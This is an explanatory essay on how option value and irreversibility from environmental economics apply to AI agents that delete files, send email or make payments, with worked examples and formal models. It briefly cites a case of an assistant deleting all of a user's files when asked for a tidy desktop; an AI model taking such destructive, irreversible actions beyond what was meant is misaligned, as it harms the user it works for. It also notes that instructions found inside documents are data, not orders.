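# Option value and irreversibility as reasons for AI agents to prefer actions that can be undone

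## What makes an action reversible, and why it matters for AI agents

An action is reversible if someone entitled to undo it can fully restore the earlier state with acceptable effort and expense. Moving a file to another folder is usually reversible, but shredding the only copy of a letter is not. Economists showed in the 1970s that when a choice is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit calculations leave out. Developers of AI agents now face the same problem, since these agents edit files, send messages and make payments with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, an AI system working on a task should favour approaches that are easy to reverse.

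### Agents, principals and tool calls

An agent is an AI system that acts through tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that an agent differs from a chatbot by working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs to ask a person something.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to clear old files from a shared drive. The manager is the agent's principal, a person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Colleagues who keep files on the drive are not principals, though a mistake may hurt them most. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, makes a similar distinction. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users. Claude should care about the wellbeing of other people it deals with,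 but it need not obey them. If it opens a document containing the words "delete everything here", it should treat those words as information rather than an order.

An AI agent acts by making tool calls. In each call, the model writes a request to a program, such as a request to list every file that nobody has opened since 2022. The program runs and returns its output to the conversation, and the model writes its next message. Some calls have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples. The text of a call that empties a folder can look much like the text of one that lists its contents.

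This matters because instructions are nearly always incomplete. The manager did not say what "old" means. OpenAI expects its models to fill in such details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world, and its *Model Spec* includes an example of this going wrong, in which a user asks for a clean desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. When a chatbot misreads a request, the user gets a useless answer and asks again, but an agent may have already changed something by the time anybody notices the mistake.

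### Four kinds of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by their effect on the world outside the agent. On the shared drive, their four classes look like this:

- Reading only. The agent lists folders and checks dates. It has changed nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- Full restoration. The agent moves a folder into an archive, and can move it back. Formally, the action *a* has an inverse *a*⁻¹, and doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was.
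- Compensation. The agent emails the whole office to announce that the 2019 contracts are gone, discovers that they are not, and sends a correction.
- No way back. The agent permanently deletes the only copy of a file.

Compensation is a later action that makes up for an earlier one without restoring the earlier state. Standard examples are giving a refund and cancelling a booking for a fee. Correcting a mistaken email to the office about contracts is another example. Everyone now has two emails instead of none, and anyone who read only the first is still wrong about the contracts.

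How reversible an action is depends on its circumstances, so the action's name is a poor guide. Zhai and colleagues list file deletion as the harmless inverse of creating a file, but also as irreversible when the data are unique and no backup exists.

Software can blur these distinctions by offering the same "undo" button for every kind of action. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, includes a rollback window that marks the effects it cannot automatically repair, so that users do not assume everything can be undone. Hidden irreversibility here means that people treat an action as reversible even though some of its effects are permanent.

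### What full restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who rate tool calls on a five-level scale of reversibility, give three conditions for exact restoration:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand records the earlier state in full.
2. Someone entitled to do so can write that state back.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Deleting a folder can meet all of them. The agent copies the folder to a backup, deletes the original, and keeps its permission to write to the drive. If the manager wants the folder back an hour later, and nobody has looked for it in the meantime, the agent can restore it.

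Small changes to this example can make the deletion harder or impossible to undo fully. If only the IT department can restore backups, the deletion fails Waghmare and Sufi's test as worded, because they require that whoever undoes an action need no one else's help. (A looser reading would count the IT department as entitled to undo the deletion, and treat the wait as part of the burden of doing so.) Or suppose that during that hour a colleague looks for a contract, finds nothing, and tells a client that the firm never signed one. The agent can still restore the file, but the client has already heard the colleague's claim.

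Sending an email is irreversible for the same reason, although the sender has a perfect copy and full control of the sending mailbox. Even if the sender could delete the message from every inbox, the people who had read it would still know what it said.

Restoring the old state can also be the wrong goal, because it can erase work done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after a later, legitimate edit to a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from the saved copy brought back the original exactly but erased the later edit in all four versions of the test file. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later one in all four. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. The four versions differed only in character set and line endings, so the test shows that this loss can happen but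 not how often, though later edits by other people are normal on a shared drive.

### The agent's memory and the state of the world

"Rolling back" an agent can mean two different things. Zhai and colleagues split an agent's situation into an epistemic state, which is the text and accumulated information it is working from, and a world state, which is everything its actions have changed outside. Because the epistemic state is only data, an operator can always cut the conversation back to an earlier point, and the agent continues as if the later part had never happened. The world state can be restored only to the extent that the agent's individual actions can be undone.

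So if the manager rewinds the agent to the moment before it emailed the office, the agent will have no record of the email, even though the office has already read it. The agent may well send it again.

Users of coding agents encounter a mild form of this. Claude Code, for example, lets users rewind a session to restore files that the agent changed with its editing tools. Anthropic warns in the documentation that rewinding does not restore files the agent changed by running commands in the shell, the text interface to the operating system, although to the user both are simply changes the agent made.

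Zhai and colleagues also consider what happens when a principal changes their mind halfway through a task. Earlier actions that conflict with the new wishes need no undoing if they only read something, and if they are fully reversible, the agent can undo them by performing the inverse action. If they allow only compensation, some loss is unavoidable whatever algorithm the agent uses, and if they are irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new request. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the result mostly restates them. It is still useful for identifying remedies. A better planner cannot unsend an email that has arrived, but the agent will have more options if its tools have a cancellation function or its plan leaves the irreversible steps until last.

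The paper also proposes a reversibility ratio, which is the share of the tools available for a task that are read-only or have effects that can be undone exactly. The ratio is easy to compute in advance, but it doesn't account for how often the agent calls each tool. An agent with ten tools, of which only a permanent-delete function is irreversible, scores 0.9 even if it calls that function a thousand times.

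Researchers have so far built few ways for AI agents to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered a rollback mechanism. Mechanisms for undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, were even rarer.

### Reversible at what price, and by whom

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) treats reversibility as a question of whether an agent can undo an action within a given budget, rather than whether it can undo it at all. In the paper's example, every step a shopping agent takes costs 1 unit, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Removing an item from the cart after adding it costs 1. Undoing an order means getting the item back in the cart, not yet bought. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for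 the item and adds it to the cart again, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent returns the item instead of cancelling, then repeats the same two steps, for a total of 12.

The figure of 12 assumes that the item stays available. If it becomes unavailable just as the agent tries to put it back in the cart, the agent has to search again, possibly many times, and there is no upper limit on how much work this could take. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish actions that an agent might be able to undo with little effort from actions that it can certainly undo within the budget. They suggest that the agent may need to ask a person before acting when no acceptable guarantee exists.

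Their model treats returning a parcel as a complete reversal because its states track only the status of the purchase, not the courier's two trips. Any claim that an action is reversible depends on a similar choice about which effects to count.

Reversibility depends on time as well as cost. The recovery window is the period during which an action can still be undone. For an order that is cheap to cancel, it closes when the parcel ships, and for a deleted file, it might close when the recycle bin empties itself after thirty days. Who has to undo the action also matters, and OpenAI prefers steps that the assistant can reverse by itself to steps that the user would have to reverse.

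How reversible a mistake is and how much harm it does are separate questions. If the agent archives the payroll spreadsheet the night before payday, anyone can move it back in seconds, but staff may go unpaid before someone works out what happened. Permanently deleting a spare copy of last year's lunch menu is irreversible but harms nobody. Waghmare and Sufi treat severity separately because even an action that someone can later make up for may do serious harm first. The worst mistakes are both severe and permanent, and Anthropic asks Claude to give appropriate weight to how much worse an unrecoverable situation is than one that is bad but recoverable.

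### Ways to make an action reversible

An agent often has some choice about how reversible its action will be. It can draft, by giving the manager a list of files it proposes to delete. It can delay, by scheduling the deletion for Friday and letting anyone cancel before then. It can quarantine the files, by moving them intact to an archive. Or it can take a snapshot, a copy from which someone can restore the drive, and then delete the files. OpenAI combines drafting and quarantining in its model answer to a user who wants a tidier mailbox. The assistant offers to list newsletters before unsubscribing from any, and to archive the old promotional emails that the user asked it to delete.

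These methods have different uses and limits. Drafting and delaying hold back the final step, so they work even for an email, provided that somebody looks at the draft or checks the schedule before the email goes out. Quarantine takes a file out of use immediately, which can help because a colleague who needs it will complain while it still exists. A snapshot lets the action go ahead in full and only records the earlier state. Someone still needs the authority to restore that state, and restoring it does not undo effects on outsiders.

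The copy also has to exist before the action. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents can back up each file before the agent's editing tools modify it. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a saved copy improves an action's rating only if the system can confirm the copy beforehand.

These precautions all take up storage, time or the manager's attention. People usually weigh that burden against the protection they give by calculating expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. If deleting the old files outright saves $100 with probability 0.95 and destroys $1,000 worth of work with probability 0.05, its expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = $45.

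Suppose that keeping the files in quarantine for a month would reveal any such mistake in time to restore them. This would remove an expected loss of $50, so it would be worth paying $20 for the quarantine, but not $80. Economists call the value of being able to use such later information quasi-option value. With real files, nobody provides the probability of 0.05, and the month may not reveal anything, so it is harder to decide when to pay for reversibility.

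## The economic case for waiting when you expect to learn

Whether a month's quarantine is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to reveal a mistake. Economists developed a method for valuing such delays by studying decisions about land and factories, and it applies to an agent's actions with few changes.

### Forests and factories

In 1967 the economist John Krutilla called for public protection of places of natural beauty, because markets give nobody an incentive to provide them. According to Dasgupta's *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics* (2017), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher started from Krutilla's plea and found another argument for conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), they showed that a wild place has additional value if nobody can restore it once it is gone and people will later learn more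 about what it is worth.

Dasgupta explains the argument with a forest that could make way for a mine. Clearing the forest brings some benefit today, but people may later learn that the forest was worth more than the cleared land. If they could regrow the forest at will, it would make sense to clear it whenever that brought any benefit today, since they could correct a mistake later. Because they can't, today's benefit must also cover the expected loss from being stuck with a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 0.4 and being stuck with it would lose them 50 in today's money, clearing has to bring more than 20 today. If they wait and clearing turns out to be right, they lose only the first period's benefit, because the mine can still open later.

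Claude Henry reached a parallel result the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), which considers a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

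Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimated this effect for a mountain area in Mexico where a wild perennial relative of corn had been found. Breeders might use the plant to produce a cheaper crop, but only if the land stays wild. Using partly hypothetical figures, they calculated expected future benefits of $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. Even so, being able to wait for research on the plant was worth $0.328 billion. Development should therefore start immediately only if its benefits in the first period alone exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. The much larger future benefits of development don't affect this comparison, because a planner who waits can still collect them.

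Firms face the same problem when they invest. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck consider a firm deciding whether to build a factory when it could not recover the building costs and does not know whether the price of its product will rise or fall. The firm is like the holder of a call option, a contract that gives the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the firm's right to decide later, which economists call a real option, so the firm should count the loss of that right among its costs.

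Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared the two theories and found that both depend on the same two conditions. Postponing an investment has value only because the firm learns something by waiting and is still free to act on what it learns.

### A model with two periods

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, fits both theories into one small model.

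1. In the first period, a decision-maker either preserves an ecosystem or develops it.
2. Between the periods, the decision-maker learns how much the ecosystem is worth.
3. In the second period, a decision-maker who preserved it chooses again. One who developed it has no choice left.

The model works equally well for an investment, with "invest" in place of "develop". Let 1 stand for developing and 0 for preserving. Let θ be the unknown fact that the decision-maker will learn, and let E mean the average over its possible values. If u₁ is the benefit in the first period and u₂ the benefit in the second, then developing now is worth

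V(now) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)].

The two numbers inside u₂ are the choices in the first and second periods, and both are 1 because development is permanent.

The value of holding off depends on what the decision-maker expects to be able to do afterwards:

- Someone who treats the decision as now or never gets V(never) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)].
- Someone who can still develop later, but expects to learn nothing, gets V(later) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x, θ)], where "max" means choosing the better x, 0 or 1.
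- Someone who will learn θ before choosing again gets V(learn) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x, θ)].

V(later) is the highest expected payoff from any single option, while V(learn) is the expected payoff from choosing the better option in each case. Without learning, the decision-maker has to choose one option for every case. With learning, they can match the choice to the case, so their average payoff is at least as high.

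Traeger then defines three quantities:

- Net present value: NPV = V(now) − V(never). Ordinary cost-benefit analysis stops here, and recommends any project whose NPV is positive.
- Simple option value: SOV = V(later) − V(never). This is the value of being able to act later even if nothing new comes to light.
- Quasi-option value: QOV = V(learn) − V(later). This is what learning adds for someone who has held off.

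Somebody who expects to learn should act now only if V(now) exceeds V(learn). Subtracting V(never) from both sides turns the left side into NPV and the right side into V(learn) − V(never), which equals QOV + SOV because V(later) cancels out. So the rule is to act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 with equal chance, for a net gain of 3 or a net loss of 1. Investing now has an expected value of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. The discount factor β is today's value of one unit received in the second period.

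| Way of holding off | Value | If β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Never invest | 0 | 0 |
| Invest later without learning | β × (½ × 3 − ½ × 1) = β | 0.9 |
| Learn, then invest only if the payoff is 4 | β × (½ × 3 + ½ × 0) = 3β/2 | 1.35 |

Hence NPV = 1, SOV = β and QOV = β/2, so waiting is better when 3β/2 exceeds 1, that is, when β exceeds 2/3. Waiting delays the gain of 3 but avoids the loss of 1. A discount factor of 2/3 corresponds to an interest rate of 50% per period, so if the wait is a year, almost any ordinary investor should wait.

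The value of waiting is QOV plus the expected value of investing next year without learning anything. With β = 0.9, that is 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35, which is more than the NPV of 1 from investing now. Comparing NPV with QOV alone would wrongly favor investing at once, because it leaves out the 0.9 the investor can still expect from the project next year.

Dixit and Pindyck measure the value of waiting differently. Their option value is the best a firm can do if it may invest now or later, minus the best it can do if it must invest now or never. In the example this is 3β/2 − 1, or zero if that figure is negative. With β = 0.9 it is 0.35, the net gain from waiting. With β = 0.5 it is zero, because the firm should invest at once, while QOV is still 0.25. QOV measures what learning would add if the firm waited, whether or not it should, which is why Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a conditional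 value of information.

Fisher had argued that quasi-option value (QOV) and Dixit and Pindyck's option value were equivalent. Traeger shows that they can differ, although they always lead to the same decision when applied correctly. Dixit and Pindyck's measure shows more directly whether to wait. Splitting the value of waiting into QOV and simple option value (SOV) shows how much of it comes from learning. This is more useful to someone designing an agent, because the designer can often change how much the agent or its principal will learn.

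These results apply to all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of these results need modifying when the decision-maker can choose any level of development between none and full.

### Old files in quarantine

The same method works for the agent clearing old files from the office drive. The illustrative figures are the earlier ones in units of $10. Deleting the files gains 10 if nobody needs them (probability 0.95) and loses 100 if somebody does (probability 0.05), so deleting them now has an expected value of 4.5.

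Alternatively, the agent can quarantine the files for a month and then delete them if nobody has asked for them. The quarantine costs 1 in storage and attention. Let q be the chance that, if somebody needs the files, the need surfaces within the month. The office now suffers the loss of 100 only if the need surfaces too late, so quarantining is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × (1 − q) × 100 − 1 = 3.5 + 5q.

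Quarantining beats deleting straight away, which is worth 4.5, only if q is greater than 0.2. If a need never surfaces in time, the quarantine wastes its cost of 1. If a need always surfaces in time, quarantining is worth 8.5, nearly twice as much as deleting. In Traeger's terms, the NPV of deletion is 4.5, the SOV is 3.5 (the value of deleting the files a month later without having learned anything) and the QOV is 5q.

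A month without complaints is also informative. If q is 0.6 and nobody asks for the files, the chance that somebody needs them falls from 5% to about 2%, so the agent can delete them with more confidence.

The value of q depends on the files. Staff will notice within days that a weekly template is gone, but if the agent quarantines last year's tax records in May, nobody might look for them until the following spring. The manager should lengthen the quarantine as long as each extra month raises 5q by more than it raises the cost.

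Fisher and Hanemann assume that knowledge about the wild corn comes from research, which goes on whether or not anyone develops the land. The office, however, learns about its files mostly because people notice they are missing from their usual place. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that an AI assistant's action yields information if the user can follow it with a correction, but none if it ends the interaction. Quarantine therefore helps the office find out who needs the files and also lets it get them back. A list of proposed deletions leaves the files where they are, so nobody misses them, and the office learns only what the person reading the list happens to know.

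### A general rule

The example generalises to any job that an agent can do in two ways, one of which keeps an undo available. The agent should choose the reversible way if

p × q × r × L > c,

where *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *q* the chance that somebody notices in time, *r* the chance that the undo then works, *L* the loss that undoing avoids, and *c* the cost of keeping the undo available. For the files, *p* is 0.05, *L* is 100, *c* is 1, and the example took it for granted that *r* is 1. If one restoration in five fails, *r* falls to 0.8 and *q* has to exceed 0.25 instead of 0.2.

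The four terms on the left are multiplied together, so an undo has no value if any of them is zero. A perfect backup doesn't help if nobody discovers the mistake until the backup has expired. It also doesn't help with harm that happens before the restoration, such as a late payroll, so *L* should include only the loss that restoration prevents.

The rule leaves out the cost of undoing the action, which Canonaco and colleagues set against a budget. If each recovery attempt costs *k*, the condition becomes p × q × (r × L − k) > c. Suppose restoring the files always works but takes staff time worth 50. Then quarantine is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds 0.4.

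Averages can also mislead if the mistakes that lose the most surface late. Suppose that half of all mistakes lose 20 and always surface in time, and the other half lose 180 and never do. The average loss is 100 and the average *q* is 0.5, so the rule gives quarantine a benefit of 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, above its cost of 1. But quarantine prevents only the small losses, so its true benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5, below the cost. It would be safer to apply the rule separately to each kind of file.

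Somebody must also be able to undo the action. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies real options to companies adopting AI, repeats an older warning that a decision taken in stages is not automatically a real option. The decision-maker needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what they can lose, and a meaningful decision still to make. A quarantine folder that empties automatically would not meet these conditions if nobody in the office knew it existed.

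When an agent summarizes its history and then deletes it, the deletion is irreversible, so the same question arises. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on Arrow and Fisher, describes an agent that manages three linked projects. Its full history contains two facts: whether the first project is finished, and whether the second has a valid audit receipt. The third project can go ahead only if both are true. The agent saves a short note of the first fact and omits the second. On the paper's scale, getting every decision wrong counts as a loss of 1. If each fact is equally likely to be true or false, an agent that has only the note faces an expected loss of at least ¼, while an agent that can still read the full history can avoid all of this loss. Keeping the history is therefore worth up to ¼, minus the cost of storing and reading it.

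Evidence from environmental economics on how much this matters in practice is thin. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa found a larger effect. The compensation they implicitly wanted for committing now, instead of taking a year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

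For an agent, too, getting the basic estimates right may matter more than refining the theory. If the chance that somebody needs the files is 10% instead of 5%, deleting them now is worth −1 instead of 4.5, and the agent shouldn't delete them even if it can't quarantine them.

### Does maximising expected value undervalue flexibility?

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, draws a much stronger conclusion from Arrow and Fisher and from Dixit and Pindyck. Li argues that expected-value optimisation, the basis of most AI design, systematically underweights quasi-option value because it treats a decision as "a one-shot calculation", so the optimiser commits too early. Li sees this as a contradiction in the architecture of AI systems that maximise expected utility, and concludes that optimisation is the wrong approach to tasks where errors are unbounded and unrecoverable.

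An agent can maximise expected value and still account for the value of waiting to learn. Quasi-option value is the difference between two expected values, and the decision-maker who gets it right in Traeger's model does so by maximising expected welfare. The argument doesn't depend on risk aversion, which is a separate reason for caution. The OECD chapter also notes that its decision rule still rests on expected values after allowing for waiting.

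Arrow, Fisher and Henry criticised a shortcut in which the planner replaces the uncertain future with its average and then chooses once and for all. Fisher concedes that the shortcut may seem irrational, but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used it. In Traeger's notation, a planner who takes it uses V(later) or V(never) when the correct value is V(learn).

Some AI planners do take the shortcut, and Li's description fits them. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies planners for simulated robots. In one example, two doors lead to a goal 10 steps away, and one of them is locked at random. A robot that guesses wrong needs 8 extra steps to reach the other door, so guessing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 steps on average. A switch shows which door is locked, and visiting it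 adds 2 steps, so looking first takes 12. A planner that must fix its whole sequence of actions in advance never visits the switch, because it cannot make the choice of door depend on what the switch shows, and the visit would only add 2 steps.

Both kinds of planner in this example minimise the expected number of steps. They differ only in whether the plan can branch on what the robot observes. In a simulated task based on the example, where the planners had a perfect simulator, branching raised the success rate from 59% to 87%.

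On four other tasks, branching improved success by only 1 to 4 percentage points. The robots in these tasks could fall through ice or break an arm without warning. The planner could observe nothing beforehand that would have changed its choice, so flexibility was worth little. The economic theory predicts this, since information is useful only if it arrives before the irreversible step.

Chowdhury and colleagues also found a problem closely related to Henry's error. Their robots plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow from an action. Because the network is trained to minimise squared error, it predicts the average of the possible outcomes. For a robot about to cross thin ice, that average lies somewhere between crossing safely and falling through, so the model never predicts a fall. Planning with eight possible futures instead of one prediction raised the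 success rate across the same four tasks from 70.1% to 91.4%. Most of that gain comes from detecting the danger, and little of it from keeping options open.

A similar shortcut can stop an agent from checking facts before it acts. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) considers an agent that values a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of an action already chosen. For the office files, that expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. Asking around would reveal a need for the files 5% of the time. If the agent will delete them whatever the answer, its expected loss is still 5 and asking only adds effort, so an agent that scores checks this way will never make one. The remedy is to score each check by the best decision the agent could make after hearing the answer, including leaving the files alone.

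It is less clear whether agents based on language models take the shortcut. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) that step-by-step reasoning makes a model behave like a greedy planner, which picks whichever next step looks best without considering where it leads. They prove that such a planner can do arbitrarily badly, and that in some environments looking one step further ahead is enough to find the best plan. In their experiments, a model had to answer questions by following links through a graph of facts. Its first step was often a link that looked promising but led away from the answer, and it rarely recovered. When the experimenters forced a correct first step, greedy planning did as well as planning with lookahead.

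These results are weak evidence about current agents. The diagnostic experiments used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The tasks contained no uncertainty, so they tested foresight but not whether a model values information that will arrive later. The proof assumes that the model scores each step by its immediate appeal, but a model that writes out what would happen if somebody asked for a deleted file next week is already looking ahead, at least in part.

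*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compares agents that plan everything at the start with agents that decide one step at a time. Planning everything at the start risks failed actions when an assumption proves wrong. Deciding step by step takes more calls to the model, and the cost of those extra calls belongs in *c*.

Even an agent that models its own later choices perfectly will undervalue flexibility if it is overconfident. Suppose it puts the probability *p* that somebody needs the old files at 0.5%, when it is really 5%. By its estimate, quarantine can save at most 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1, so it deletes the files immediately, whatever the probability *q* that a need surfaces in time. If *q* is really 0.6, it gives up an expected gain of 5 × 0.6 − 1 = 2. The error is in the estimate of *p*, so better planning would not correct it,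 but a standing instruction to quarantine files before deleting them would.

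## When the theory does not favour the reversible choice

Quarantining the old files made sense because waiting a month did little harm and gave colleagues time to notice if anything was missing. Waiting isn't always so harmless or informative. A cheap fare may sell out while an agent waits for confirmation, and some mistakes come to light only after somebody has acted. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when the prospect of learning more should make people warier of irreversible steps, but they disagree about how often the exceptions matter.

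### The irreversibility effect, stated exactly

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, define the effect by comparing two decision-makers. Both face the same choice and start with the same beliefs, but one of them will receive a more informative signal before choosing again. Let x\* be the best first choice for the one who will learn more, x\*\* the best first choice for the other, and x̂ the choice that leaves the most room for manoeuvre later. The irreversibility effect holds if

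|x\* − x̂| ≤ |x\*\* − x̂|.

A decision-maker who expects to learn more should start at least as close to the most flexible choice as one who expects to learn less. This is weaker than a rule to choose the reversible option, because both may rightly do something irreversible, as long as the one who expects to learn more does no more of it than the other.

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) defines one signal as more informative than another if anyone, whatever their decision, would do at least as well with the first as with the second.

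When the choice is all or nothing, the effect always holds. Someone who takes the irreversible step now gets the same expected payoff however much they later learn, while better information can only help someone who waits. So if waiting is best with a poor signal, it is also best with a good one. This proof assumes that the signal arrives whatever the decision-maker does and that the loss from waiting is the same for either signal.

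It gets harder when an agent can choose how much to do, such as how many of a thousand folders to delete.

### Epstein's condition

Let x be the first choice and ξ the decision-maker's later beliefs, written as a list of probabilities. Let J(x, ξ) be the best expected payoff still available in the second period to someone who chose x and now believes ξ. The slope J_x is the amount that a little more x would add to that payoff. Epstein proved that:

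- if J_x is convex in ξ, then x\* ≥ x\*\*, so expecting to learn more calls for at least as much x;
- if J_x is concave in ξ, then x\* ≤ x\*\*;
- if J_x is neither, the answer can go either way, depending on which signals one compares.

A function is convex if spreading out its inputs, while keeping their average fixed, never lowers its average value. A better signal spreads out later beliefs in this way. It moves them further from today's belief, but nobody can predict the direction, so their average still equals today's belief. If J_x is convex, a better signal therefore raises the average later payoff from an extra unit of x, or leaves it unchanged, so it makes sense to choose more x now.

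For the office drive, let x be the quantity of files that the agent keeps this month. Keeping a batch for good avoids a loss of 100 if somebody needs it and gives up a gain of 10 if nobody does. Let ξ now be the agent's later belief that somebody needs the batch. Compared with having deleted it already, still having the batch is then worth

J_x = max(0, 100ξ − 10(1 − ξ)).

J_x is zero until ξ reaches about 9%, because the agent can still delete the batch next month, and then it climbs, which makes it convex. If no news comes, ξ stays at 5% and J_x is zero. If a signal will reveal the truth, ξ becomes 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so J_x averages 0.05 × 100 = 5. An agent that expects the signal therefore has more reason to keep the files than one that expects no news.

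A weak signal may not change the agent's decision. Suppose it will move the agent's belief to either 2% or 8%. Both are below 9%, so the agent would delete the batch either way and gains nothing from having kept it.

Epstein's example is a planner who decides how much farmland to pave over for highways, knowing that nobody can turn highway back into farmland. J_x has the same shape in this case, so the more the planner expects to learn, the less land they should pave. Similarly, a producer who can order machines early at a low price, or later at a higher one, should order fewer early if they expect to get better information about prices.

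### How widely the effect holds

Epstein also found cases in which the prospect of better information does not favour keeping options open. In one, a person divides their wealth among three periods and will learn something about investment returns before the second. If they strongly prefer steady consumption, the prospect of learning this leads them to save less at the start, even though saving more would keep more options open. They expect to invest more wisely later, which makes them better off overall, and they spend part of that gain now.

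Another case is a firm that buys capital now and hires labour later, after getting news about the price of its product. The prospect of learning may raise or lower the amount of capital it should buy, depending on how easily labour can replace capital. According to Narain and colleagues, Epstein took this as evidence against the irreversibility effect. They reply that the most flexible amount of capital also depends on how easily labour can replace it. If labour is a good substitute, a small factory is flexible, because the firm can hire more people when the price turns out high. If labour is a poor substitute, only a large factory lets the firm expand. They measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can reach, and find that the prospect of learning moves the firm towards the more flexible amount of capital in both situations.

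This reply depends on changing the definition of flexibility. Earlier writers measured it by the later choices that remain open, and here these are the same however much capital the firm buys. The new measure is still reasonable, since firms buy capital to produce things. It also matters for agents, because doing less is not always the flexible choice. An agent that has to book a meeting room before it knows how many people will come keeps more flexibility by booking the larger one.

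Narain and colleagues conclude that the effect holds more widely than economists had inferred from Epstein's condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still show the effect. They accept only two true violations, the savings example and one by Freixas and Laffont, and consider both special. The savings example depends on a strong preference for even benefits, whereas a standard cost-benefit analysis adds up discounted benefits. Freixas and Laffont's example needs a benefit function that falls and then rises again as the choice increases, and economists normally assume functions without such a dip. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds a more intuitive test: the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

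Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for option value to favour the reversible choice. They found that the effect is ambiguous in general but clear in some models, including all the classical ones. Economists have mostly studied models where the effect is clear, so they may overestimate how general it is.

Many of an agent's decisions are all or nothing, like whether to send an email. For these, the irreversibility effect holds without any special condition on the benefit function, as long as new information arrives without the agent having to act and waiting does no harm of its own. So for agents, a failure of either assumption is probably a bigger worry than an unusual benefit function.

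### When waiting is irreversible too

Climate policy is the standard example of a choice where both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before the science is settled. But money spent on replacing coal plants can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait.

Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions. His theorem therefore cannot confirm or refute the common view that the prospect of better information calls for stronger action now. In a working-paper version, they also added learning to an existing empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, policymakers who expected to learn about the damage should cut emissions less today than those who did not.

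A likely explanation for this result is that policymakers who get bad news can still respond by emitting less from then on. If they would never want to take gas back out of the air, being unable to do so does them no harm, and being able to make well-aimed cuts later makes untargeted cuts now less urgent. Sunk investment doesn't explain the result, because the model contained no irreversible spending on abatement.

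Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, model the irreversibility of pollution and of the investment to reduce it together. A pollutant builds up and slowly decays, with random fluctuations, and a planner decides how high its stock should get before paying a one-time sunk cost to reduce emissions. When the fluctuations are small, a slight increase in them can raise or lower this threshold. The threshold falls if reducing emissions is cheap relative to the damage, but the sunk investment matters more as the cost rises. When the fluctuations are large enough, the planner should act immediately.

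That last result arises because damage in the model grows faster than the stock of pollutant, so larger swings in the stock raise the average damage while the cost of acting stays the same. This has little to do with keeping options open. Saphores and Carr note that Pindyck had reached the opposite conclusion, that uncertainty favours delay, in a model where the social cost of the damage was uncertain.

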